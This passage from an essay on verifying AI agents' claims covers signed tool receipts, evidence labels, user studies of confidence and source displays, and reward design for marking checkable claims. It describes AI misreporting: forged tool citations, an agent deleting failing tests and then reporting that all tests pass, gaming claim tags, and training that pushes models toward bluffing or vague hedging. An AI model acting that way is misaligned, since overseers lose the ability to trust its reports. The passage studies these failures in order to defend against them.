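*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system in which the runtime (the program that carries out an agent's commands) writes a receipt whenever the agent uses a tool. The receipt records the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, some important facts and the time. The runtime signs the receipt with a key the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a test it never ran.

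The model then writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt it relies on and one of six categories, each of which has its own check. The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

| Source of the claim | What the software checks | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | The figures match the receipt | A: all 312 tests pass |
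| Inference | The facts it starts from appear in a receipt | B: the slowdown came from a missing index |
| Comparison | The comparison is valid | "This table is built like the orders table" |
| Outside source | The agent fetched that source | "The manual recommends an index here" |
| Absence | The tool returned no results | C: the repair changed no customer record |
| No evidence | Nothing, so the software flags the claim | E: the new design is easier to maintain |

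The reader sees the answer with a trust level, from "fully verified" down to "ungrounded". When a claim contradicts its receipt, the software blocks the answer or only adds a warning, depending on the operator's settings. If the model omits its tags, the software treats the whole answer as ungrounded. The models tested, which are now old, supplied the tags in 85% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

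To test the system, its developer built 1,800 agent responses in four languages and planted errors in 1,200 of them.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Cites a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Reports "nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Misstates a fact | 89.1% |
| Misstates a count | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a fact | 82.3% |
| Cites a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

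The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%. But each type of error appears equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, which is 87%. Both numbers are well above the 68% for the best alternative, a small program trained to recognise suspicious answers. The receipts add about 12 milliseconds to a response and no charge for extra model calls. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers took three to five seconds, cost three cents and caught 45% of the errors.

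The software raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Most real responses may be clean, so even this low rate could produce many false warnings. If 5% of an agent's responses contained such an error, only a little over half of the warnings would be correct at the 91% detection rate.

The weak result for inferences matters most for B, because the software relies partly on the model to label its own inferences. A model that tagged every claim as direct output could defeat this part of the check, but the software would still catch wrong counts and invented tool calls.

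The receipts protect the owner against a model that misreports what its tools returned, but not against a dishonest operator. Figuera criticises the scheme for this, because the operator controls the runtime that signs the receipts. This may not worry the owner if the shop runs the software itself, but if she hires the agent from a vendor that also holds the signing key, she has to trust the vendor.

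### Turning evidence scores into labels

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) is more ambitious because it tries to grade how well the evidence supports a claim. It proposes an open specification for the record that should accompany an AI system's answer. The record links claims to evidence and contains several scores. Software reduces these scores to one of six labels by applying the first of the following rules that fits.

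| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| Stable | Grounded confidence and attribution at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 |
| Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| Uncertain | No other rule fits |

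Declared confidence is the figure the system reports for itself, while grounded confidence is calculated from recorded components. The "probable" rule therefore lets the system's own confidence affect the label. For example, a claim might have an evidence score of 0.40 and a grounded confidence of 0.50, and trigger none of the first four rules. It is labeled "uncertain" if the system declares a confidence of 0.40 but "probable" if it declares 0.50, even though the evidence is the same.

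When the software can't measure a score, it must record that the score is missing and why, instead of entering a zero. It also skips any condition that needs the score. This is more honest than inventing a number, but skipping those conditions can leave a stale claim without the "outdated" label if nobody measured its freshness.

Labels are only as reliable as the scores used to assign them, and Ozturk and Aydiner report poor results for some ways of measuring support. They tested one score, which measured how much vocabulary a claim shared with its source, on 105 constructed claims. The source supported 29 of these claims, contradicted 64 and did not address 12. Contradicted claims scored 0.89 on average, higher than the 0.78 average for supported claims. Changing one number or date can reverse a statement while leaving nearly all its words in place. For example, "The repair changed 3 customer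 records" shares most of its words with a log entry reading "The repair changed 0 customer records."

The designers also compared the silent cases with the contradicted ones. They wanted the silent claim to score higher in at least 65% of pairs, but it did so in 0.8%, about 6 of 768. According to Ozturk, this score isn't used to compute the label or the grounded confidence, so the failure doesn't show that the labels are wrong. But the score stays in the record with the status "measured", which a reader could easily take as a sign that the source supports the claim.

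A second program looked for contradictions in numbers, dates, names and negation. In a later rerun on constructed claims, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims. The main version tested on 236 answers from a live system also flagged claims the source did not mention. It caught 33 of 59 invented answers, flagged 46 of 137 clean ones and missed its acceptance criteria. The developers had not connected the contradiction detector to the live scores. The two tests used different labels, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the detection rates for receipts, which also come from planted errors, would hold in real use.

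In another test, the developers ran six checks on one record from the working system. Its signature was valid, but three checks failed and the software could not measure the other two, so the record was not acceptable. One failed check compared the record's contents with the signed fingerprint. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because the copy given to a reviewer may leave out fields that the fingerprint covers.

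All of these results are internal and concern particular software, not the specification in general. Ozturk founded Nage AI, which develops the software, and Aydiner advises the company. Neither the labels nor the support scores have yet had the human evaluation that the two propose. Their willingness to publish failures makes the negative results fairly credible, but nobody outside the company has replicated them.

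### What a matching record leaves open

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) separates two possible meanings of "verified". A program can verify that an output meets a stated specification, such as matching a record. To verify that the output is true of the world, the program would need a formal description of the world, which the paper does not attempt.

A mark can be accurate even when the record behind it is unreliable. If the shop's tests were badly written, all 312 could pass on broken software, and the mark on A would still be accurate. In the trial of receipts, 98.7% of the claims marked "fully verified" were correct, and most of the others were wrong because the tool had returned bad data.

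The program may also compare a claim with the wrong record. Suppose the agent searches for changed rows in an old, unused copy of the customer table. The tool returns no results, the receipt is genuine, and C passes the check for absence. To catch this, the program would have to know which table the shop's website reads from.

A record can even list evidence that the model never saw. Ozturk and Aydiner tested a system in which one component selected passages and another packed them into the model's input. The selected passages contained the answer for 221 questions, but the packing step cut it out for 118 of them. After they repaired the fault, all 221 answers reached the model in that test. Before the repair, a log of the selected passages would have overstated what the model received.

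Omissions are harder to detect. The agent could delete five failing tests, leaving 312, and then truthfully report that all tests pass. The receipt for the last run would match the report. With a complete set of receipts, the software could list every tool call that the report doesn't mention, including the deletion. But an agent may make hundreds of calls in a day, and somebody has to decide which ones the owner needed to know about.

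An inference can be wrong even when all of its premises match the records. For B, receipts could confirm the new index, the server restart and the faster pages, but none of the three systems can determine whether the index or the restart caused the speedup.

### How many of the five claims

One objection to such systems is that they cover only numbers and tool calls, while people mostly want explanations, predictions and advice. The five claims in the shop's report give a rough idea of how serious the objection is. The entries below are estimates based on each system's published rules and assume that the shop has suitable records.

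| Claim | Proof-Carrying Numbers | Tool Receipts | Knowledge Layer Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 312 tests pass | Marks the number only | Verified | Perhaps "stable" |
| B: missing index | No mark | Labelled an inference | Perhaps "probable" |
| C: no record changed | Only if reworded as "0 rows changed" | Verified | Perhaps "stable" |
| D: fast through the sale | No mark | Not verified | Perhaps "speculative" |
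| E: easier to maintain | No mark | Not verified | Perhaps "uncertain" |
| Claims marked as matching the evidence | 1 or 2 | 2 | About 2 |

The Knowledge Layer Model could label all five, but a label such as "probable" doesn't tell the engineer whether she can check a claim today. The count of one for Proof-Carrying Numbers is also generous. The system could match "312" to a record of how many tests exist, even if three of them failed, because it doesn't check the word "all". For D (pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale), an agent could link "200" to a stored target for load times and get a badge on a forecast. Auditors who sample the marks could find such links, which the matching program would miss.

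So the objection is largely right about coverage. The engineer can settle A, B and C in half a day with the old copy of the table, but these systems would mark only A and C. Marking those two is still useful, especially since the marks are unlikely to be false when the records are good.

Developers are extending the range of claims that software can check. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a program that checks financial figures against company filings, including figures that must be calculated, and returns "verified", "violated" or "abstain". *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines several tool outputs in a proof that a computer can check. In its example, the answer 34 is calculated from four recorded values, as (17 + 19) − (2 + 0). A similar program could check the word "all" in claim A by confirming that the number of tests passed equals the number of tests that exist.

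An agent can also create the missing record. For B, it could restore the old database on a spare machine, add only the index and time the pages with a tool it can't alter. It could then report a marked observation, such as "With only the index added, the average load time fell from 900 to 180 milliseconds." B would remain an inference, but the engineer would only have to judge whether the trial was fair, rather than take half a day to run it. A trial in December can't measure January's load times, and E would still depend on what the engineer finds easy to maintain.

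## What readers do when claims carry labels

Suppose software has accurately marked claims A (all 312 tests pass) and C (the repair changed no customer record) as ones the engineer can check now. The marks could let her spend her half hour checking claims instead of working out which ones she can check. But she might take a mark to mean that somebody has already checked the claim, and so not check it at all.

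A mark could make checking cheaper and still leave the shop worse off. In the earlier figures for A, rerunning the tests costs $10 and skipping them costs $100 on average. If the engineer reruns them after half of the agent's repairs, missed errors cost the shop an average of $50 per repair and checks cost $5, for a total of $55. If a mark halves the cost of each check but reassures her so much that she reruns the tests after only 30% of repairs, the total rises to $71.50.

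The closest evidence on which effect is larger comes from experiments with other labels, such as confidence scores, source links, explanations and warnings.

### Confidence displays

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters how finely an AI shows its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw shading behind each word, darker where the model had been less certain.

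| | No display | Whole answer | Each reasoning step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7% | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

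Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, with an odds ratio of 1.62 (1 would mean no effect). Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The diagram had no clear effect on agreement, but it made people less likely to open links (odds ratio 0.42) or search the web (0.81). None of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly.

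Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Marks could have the same effect, because a marked report also splits a text into claims and attaches a mark to each, and the orderly layout may make the report look as if somebody has examined it. However, the size of the effect is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives link-opening rates for the diagram group of 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 32%. The displays also looked different and used scores that the model produced in different ways, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results.

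These labels were confidence scores and did not mark which claims a reader could check. A low score gives a reader reason to doubt an answer, but the reader still has to work out how to check it. One participant searched the web carefully, felt very confident, and got only half the questions right.

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. One said that a label would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", but another took high confidence to mean that "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings of "confidence" during a single interview.

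The researchers then showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no indicator. People rated answers with high-confidence labels only slightly more accurate than answers with low-confidence labels, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale. The type of indicator accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no significant effect on their trust.

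The effect's disappearance isn't surprising, because an engineer who has just watched the tests fail no longer needs a label on A. For marks, it matters more whether people check before they know the answer, but a screenshot gave participants nothing to open or run.

After the correct answer was revealed, average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. This matters for marks too, because if the engineer reads a mark on A as approval and the tests then fail, she may stop trusting marks, even though the mark correctly showed that A could be checked.

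### Sources that few people open

A source link resembles a mark more closely than a confidence score does, because it gives the reader somewhere to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

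| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Answered correctly overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row averages the results for right and wrong AI answers. The scores are low partly because the researchers had kept only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

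Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a good mark should do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and had given sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

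Even among people who opened a link, 63% gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate. Finding the relevant fact on a web page takes work, and a reader can miss it or misread it. Those mistakes are much less likely with a command that reruns the shop's tests and prints the number of failures.

The study also gives some support to the fear that marks will reassure readers who don't check them. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, but they opened a link in only 28% of those cases. Some of the extra confidence may have come from people who had checked and corrected the AI, and the rest from people reassured by links they never opened.

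In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% of whom said they double-checked information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more did not report checking less (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). If this holds generally, marks could raise trust without reducing checking.

Pyae used only one question to measure trust and one to measure checking, and most participants were students, many in technical fields. People may also say they check more than they do. The click records from Kim and colleagues deserve more weight, although their participants had less reason to check because nothing depended on the answers.

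A developer could require the engineer to confirm each marked claim before she accepts the report, though she could click "confirmed" without running a test. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied a research tool with checkpoints where users had to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final review. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 35% of the 63 participants rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers did not measure how carefully participants used the checkpoints, so the result shows their attitude rather than a failure to check.

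### When an explanation helps

Kim and colleagues found, as many earlier studies had, that explanations increased agreement with wrong answers. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose that this happens because an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision.

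In one example, a person has to judge an AI's claim that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is much faster than finding a path, and she only has to solve the mazes where the AI's path fails.

Another example is a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the words of praise. The highlights accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader can't tell from them alone whether the classification is right.

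Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the person working alone is right with probability h, and she can always tell whether the AI is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining problems herself, so she is right with probability

a + (1 − a) × h.

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% accuracy when she can verify the answers of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she couldn't verify them, she would do best to ignore the AI.

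Fok and Weld cite 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking but doesn't prove the theory. Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and the five successful tasks, such as trivia questions and mazes, may have suited human-AI teams for other reasons. A stronger test would vary how verifiable the explanation is within one task. Fok and Weld suggest asking people which of three exits from a maze is closest. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but that showing only the shortest path to the AI's chosen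 exit would not, because the person would still have to work out the other two.

Claim B (the slowdown came from a missing index) has the same structure. A log showing that pages loaded faster after the agent added the index is like a path to one exit, but the engineer also needs to know what the server restart alone would have done. Three paragraphs about how indexes work would be more like the highlighted words of praise, since she could agree with all of them and still not know what caused the slowdown.

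*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations work on easy and hard decisions. In the study, 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

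The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score was

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 80% choose the same profession, the score is 0.25.

On easy decisions, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlights. This benefit shrank as difficulty increased, and the study's estimates imply that it disappeared at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where only 60% of unaided people chose the same profession. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, but the change with difficulty was not statistically significant. Even on easy decisions with highlights, wrong suggestions made people less accurate than they were without an AI.

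Zhang and colleagues think that people could use the highlights to catch an error only when they could easily have answered the question themselves. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, and it limits what an agent can achieve by explaining its reasoning. The owner is least able to judge B, D (pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale) and E (the new design is easier to maintain), so an explanation would probably help her least with those claims. A pointer is less subject to this limit, because the engineer can rerun the tests without any opinion about whether they will pass. The engineer does need to know how to run them, so the same pointer may be useless to the owner.

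### What happens to the claims without labels

Labels on some claims can change what readers think of the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with a group that saw no warnings, this group believed the headlines with warnings somewhat less and the rest somewhat more.

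This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines, never make mistakes and put a warning on every false one they find. A headline without a warning is either true (probability 0.5) or false and unexamined (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so the chance that it is true is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The reader would go wrong by overestimating how many headlines the fact-checkers had examined.

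In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Putting warnings on some false headlines again made people more willing to share false headlines that had no warning. When the researchers also labeled some of the true headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers could now tell that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines.

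Because a checkability mark is not a warning, it could either raise or lower trust in unmarked claims. An overseer will trust them more if she thinks the system marks claims it doubts, and less if she takes a mark as a sign of truth. Suppose she believes that 80% of the system's claims are true, and that it marks 60% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones. She should then give an unmarked claim a 67% chance of being true. If she thought the system marked true and false claims at the same rate, her estimate should stay at 80%.

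Some participants in the study by Kim and colleagues distrusted answers without sources. One called the absence of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had gone against the AI when it gave none. But overall, when the AI gave no explanation, participants agreed with its answers about as often without sources (72.7%) as with them (70.8%). People may say they distrust unmarked claims and then accept them anyway, much as the trip planners relied more on uncertain advice without reporting more trust in it.

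The studies suggest different effects on D if marks work like the labels they tested.

| Study | Finding | What might happen to D, which has no mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues | Headlines without warnings gained credibility | It gains credibility if readers take marks as signs of doubt |
| Kim and colleagues | Some people distrusted answers without sources | It loses credibility with some readers |
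| Villavicencio and colleagues | Shaded words raised agreement with whole answers | Readers accept it more, along with the rest of the report |
| Warren and colleagues | Confidence and source labels had small effects | Little changes |
| Zhang and colleagues | People accepted more wrong advice on hard decisions | The owner relies on it because she has no forecast of her own |

A missing mark can also have more than one cause. D has no mark because nobody can settle it yet, but B might have none only because the software couldn't match it to a record. If the engineer assumes that every unmarked claim can't be checked, she will skip B, even when checking it would be well worth the effort.

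Newspapers have a similar problem with labels such as "opinion" and "analysis". *How can news organizations help readers tell the difference* (Wang, 2017) reports that the Duke Reporters' Lab studied 49 publications and found that only 20 labelled the type of article even once. Readers therefore can't assume that an unlabelled article is straight news.

Readers may also ignore a label when they already have a view. In its 2018 survey, the Pew Research Center named a news outlet beside some statements. Republicans and Democrats were still more likely to call a statement factual if it appealed to their own side, whichever outlet appeared beside it. The survey tested source labels on political statements, so it is weak evidence of how an engineer would react to a mark on a database claim.

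### Designing marks and testing them

The strongest case is for putting the evidence, or a quick way to get it, right beside the claim. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred short excerpts to bare links because the excerpts showed which part of a source supported the answer. For A, the agent could show the last line of the test log and a button that reruns the tests. A symbol alone would give readers the same reassurance without making the claim easier to check.

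The label should describe an action. "Rerun the tests (2 minutes)" is harder to mistake for approval than a green tick or the word "checkable". If software has already compared the claim with a record, the label should name the comparison, as in "matches the test server's log from Monday, 4:10 p.m.", so the engineer can see exactly what the program checked.

Marks should apply to whole claims, not single words. Word-by-word shading raised agreement without improving accuracy, and some people who saw it called it "visual noise". Long explanations should stay hidden until the reader asks for them, since they can make a wrong claim more convincing.

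The agent should also say why a claim has no mark. It could write "can't be checked until the January sale" beside D, "a matter of judgment" beside E, and "not assessed" beside any claim the software didn't examine. These notes would remove doubt about what a missing mark means, which is the remedy that worked for Pennycook and colleagues. They may not work as well in a forty-claim report, where labels on every claim could become clutter.

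If a company wants proof that the engineer checked a claim, it should ask for something she can get only by checking, such as a code that the test server prints at the end of each run. The code would show that she ran the tests, though not that she thought about the result.

All of these recommendations extrapolate from other kinds of label. A direct experiment would give people the same forty-claim report in four versions: no marks, marks alone, marks with pointers, and marks with pointers and a reason for each missing mark. The researchers would plant errors in both marked and unmarked claims and make some marks false. Each participant would have thirty minutes and the tools to run the checks. The researchers would record which checks people ran, which errors they caught and which false claims they accepted, rather than ask participants how much they trusted the report.

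The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose each report contains eight errors and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 50% to 60%. If every error were an independent test, each group would need about 385 errors. But a careful reader will tend to catch several, so the tests are not independent. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers in planning their study. That correlation would multiply the number of errors needed by 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, to about 920 per group. The experiment would then need 115 people in each of four groups, or 460 in total. Comparing engineers with shop owners would take about twice as many people.

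Reliance on forecasts needs a different measure. Researchers usually count reliance as a mistake if the AI turns out to be wrong, but Fok and Weld object that a patient who chooses the world's best doctor hasn't chosen badly just because the treatment fails. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. For claims like D, the experiment could therefore use forecasts from systems with known track records and test whether people rely more on the better forecasters.

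The experiment should also assign a cost to each error. Marks could help people catch more false claims like A and C but lead them to accept more like B and D. If an error in B or D costs the shop more, the shop could lose money even though its engineer catches more errors in total.

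## Training a model to mark its claims

Marks help an overseer only if they are accurate, so a developer has to choose rewards that teach the model to place them accurately. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a person or program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to mark the claims its overseer can check now. But researchers have trained models to state their confidence, decline questions, forecast events and admit misconduct, and those experiments give a fair idea of which rewards might work for marks and which would backfire.

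### Why the obvious reward fails

The simplest scheme pays the model an amount a when a checker confirms a marked claim, charges it b when the checker refutes one, and gives 0 for a claim without a mark. If a claim has a chance p of passing, marking it earns on average

p × a − (1 − p) × b.

This is positive only when p exceeds b / (a + b). With a = 1 and b = 4, the model gains by marking a claim only if it is more than 80% sure the claim will pass.

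Suppose the agent is 98% sure of A (all 312 tests pass) but only 60% sure of C (the repair changed no customer record), because its comparison script was rough. The expected reward is 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90 for marking A and 0.60 − 1.60 = −1 for marking C. The agent therefore leaves C unmarked, although the engineer could find out that afternoon whether C is true. A mark now means that the agent expects the claim to pass, rather than that the engineer can check it.

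Such marks direct the engineer away from the claims most likely to be false. Suppose a report has fifteen checkable claims, and the agent is 98% sure of ten and 60% sure of five. If its confidence is accurate, 2.2 of the fifteen are false on average. If it marks only the ten, an engineer who checks every marked claim will find an average of 0.2 false claims and miss the other 2. The scheme also does nothing to stop the agent from marking claims that can't be checked. If the checker can't reach a verdict on E (the new design is easier to maintain), the agent neither gains nor loses by marking it.

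Models can learn this kind of threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating in the prompt how confident a model must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model on such prompts. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. Its accuracy fell short of the 90% target, but it had clearly learned to decline when in doubt. This behaviour is useful for answering questions, but an agent that learned to withhold marks in the same way would hide the claims that most need checking.

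An earlier attempt at the same training failed for a reason that also matters when setting a penalty for false marks. He and colleagues trace much of the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the group. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1 after the division, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The model therefore got little information about how bad a mistake was. Removing the division restored that information.

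### Scoring the verdict instead

The fix is to score each mark on whether the checker reached a verdict within the overseer's budget, whatever the verdict was, and to reward true claims with a separate score. If a mark earns 1 when the checker reaches a verdict and loses 1 when it doesn't, the agent gains on average by marking any claim with more than a 50% chance of being settled. If the checker has a 95% chance of settling C, marking C earns 0.90 on average, even with a 40% chance that the checker will find C false. Marking D (pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale) loses 1, because nobody can settle it in December.

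The checker has to stand in for a particular overseer. For the engineer, it might be a program with server access and half a day, and for the owner, one with only a web browser and ten minutes. A developer could name the overseer and time limit in the prompt and vary them between tasks, as He and colleagues varied the confidence target. Their success with one model suggests that an agent could learn to mark the same report differently for the engineer and the owner, although a description like "an owner who can't read code" is harder for a model to interpret than a target like "80%".

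The developer also has to define carefully what counts as a verdict. Rhodes found that a program and a model judge can agree every time on a matter of opinion, so verdicts should rest, where possible, on attested records or a rerun of the agent's work.

Many checks can also settle a claim in only one direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with training on checks that can reliably reject some bad answers but can't certify good ones. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes three tests may still be wrong. An incomplete log can likewise refute C but can't confirm it. If the trainer counted "found nothing wrong" as a verdict, the agent would learn to mark claims that the checker had barely examined. For C, a pass should count only if the checker compared every row.

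*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) comes closest to a reward for checkability. It trains a model to break text into small claims, and a judge model gives zero to any claim that isn't one complete sentence making one verifiable statement. Claims that pass this test score higher if a reader could use them alone to find evidence, if they name things explicitly, and if they keep necessary details such as dates. The reward for the whole output is a geometric mean, so a single zero makes it zero. This suits a program that lists claims to look up, but in a work report it would penalize the agent for including E at all. The judge also bases its score on the sentence and its source, not on what a particular overseer can check today.

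### What a model gains by saying less

Separating the two scores fixes the marks, but the agent can still have a reason to avoid checkable claims. If a true checkable claim scores 1 and a false one scores −4, an agent that is 60% sure of C expects to score −1 by stating it. Marking C would add only 0.90, so the agent does better to leave C out, or to write "the repair should not have affected customer records", which no check can refute.

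*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a similar choice. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program tests that input. If it answers "correct", it is rewarded without any check, even if it knows the function is buggy.

Let v be the payment for the unchecked answer, r the payment for an input that works, and p the share of the model's inputs that work before this training. The bluff earns v every time, and an honest attempt earns p × r on average, so honesty should survive when

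p × r / v > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven sets of experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in wholesale bluffing. Honesty generally collapsed when the ratio was well below 1. Some runs with a ratio just above 1 drifted towards bluffing before recovering, so a developer who stopped training early could draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a grader gives the vague sentence about customer records a reward of 0.6 for sounding reassuring, and gives C a reward of 1 if the check confirms it. If the check confirms half of the agent's claims like C, the ratio of C's expected reward to the vague sentence's is 0.5 × 1 / 0.6, or 0.83, so training would favour the vague sentence. Raising the reward for C to 1.5 would raise the ratio to 1.25, and training would then favour C.

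Rewarding checkable answers too heavily causes a different error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained labeled about half of all correct functions as buggy. An agent with a similar incentive might replace D, which the owner needs, with a claim she has no use for, such as "pages loaded in 140 milliseconds today".

Real checks also worked better than random rewards in the experiments. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, all four runs with a real checker lost most of their honesty and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest. In four other runs, a lottery rewarded honest answers regardless of quality, giving the same average reward as the checker at the start, and honesty collapsed in all four. With a real checker, the model's attempts improved during training and earned more reward as they did. This suggests rewarding checkable claims generously at first and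 reducing the reward once the agent makes them well. On a harder logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where the same model, trained at that ratio from the start, fell to 4–15% and was at most 47% honest by the end.

These were small models choosing between two answers, so the exact ratios won't carry over to a forty-claim report. But the models don't seem to have drifted into bluffing out of ignorance. On one logic task, the right answer could still be recovered with a simple probe of the model's internal activity after its honesty had fallen sharply.

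A reward that favours unverifiable claims would encourage vague wording, a habit that models may already have. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by AI models with 150 by people, half of them experts, and counted "performed hesitancy", meaning phrases that sound uncertain but give no reason for the uncertainty, such as a passing remark that a matter is complex. The models used about 11 of these phrases per hundred sentences, and both groups of people used about 6. The difference is suggestive at best, because the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how often they hedged, and because a language model labelled the essays without a full check against human labels.

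### Coverage without padding

One way to stop an agent from leaving claims out is to give it a list of questions that every report must answer. For a database repair, the list might ask whether the tests passed, whether any customer record changed, what caused the fault and how the site will perform under heavy traffic. Training then penalizes the agent for each missing answer.

If the penalty for silence is as large as the penalty for a false claim, the agent will state C even when it thinks C is probably false. A better rule lets the agent write "I did not compare the customer records" for a smaller penalty. If that penalty is 2, and the agent still gains 1 for a true claim and loses 4 for a false one, it does better by stating C whenever it is more than 40% sure. An agent that is 45% sure would then state C flatly, which is hardly honest, so it also needs a way to express doubt.

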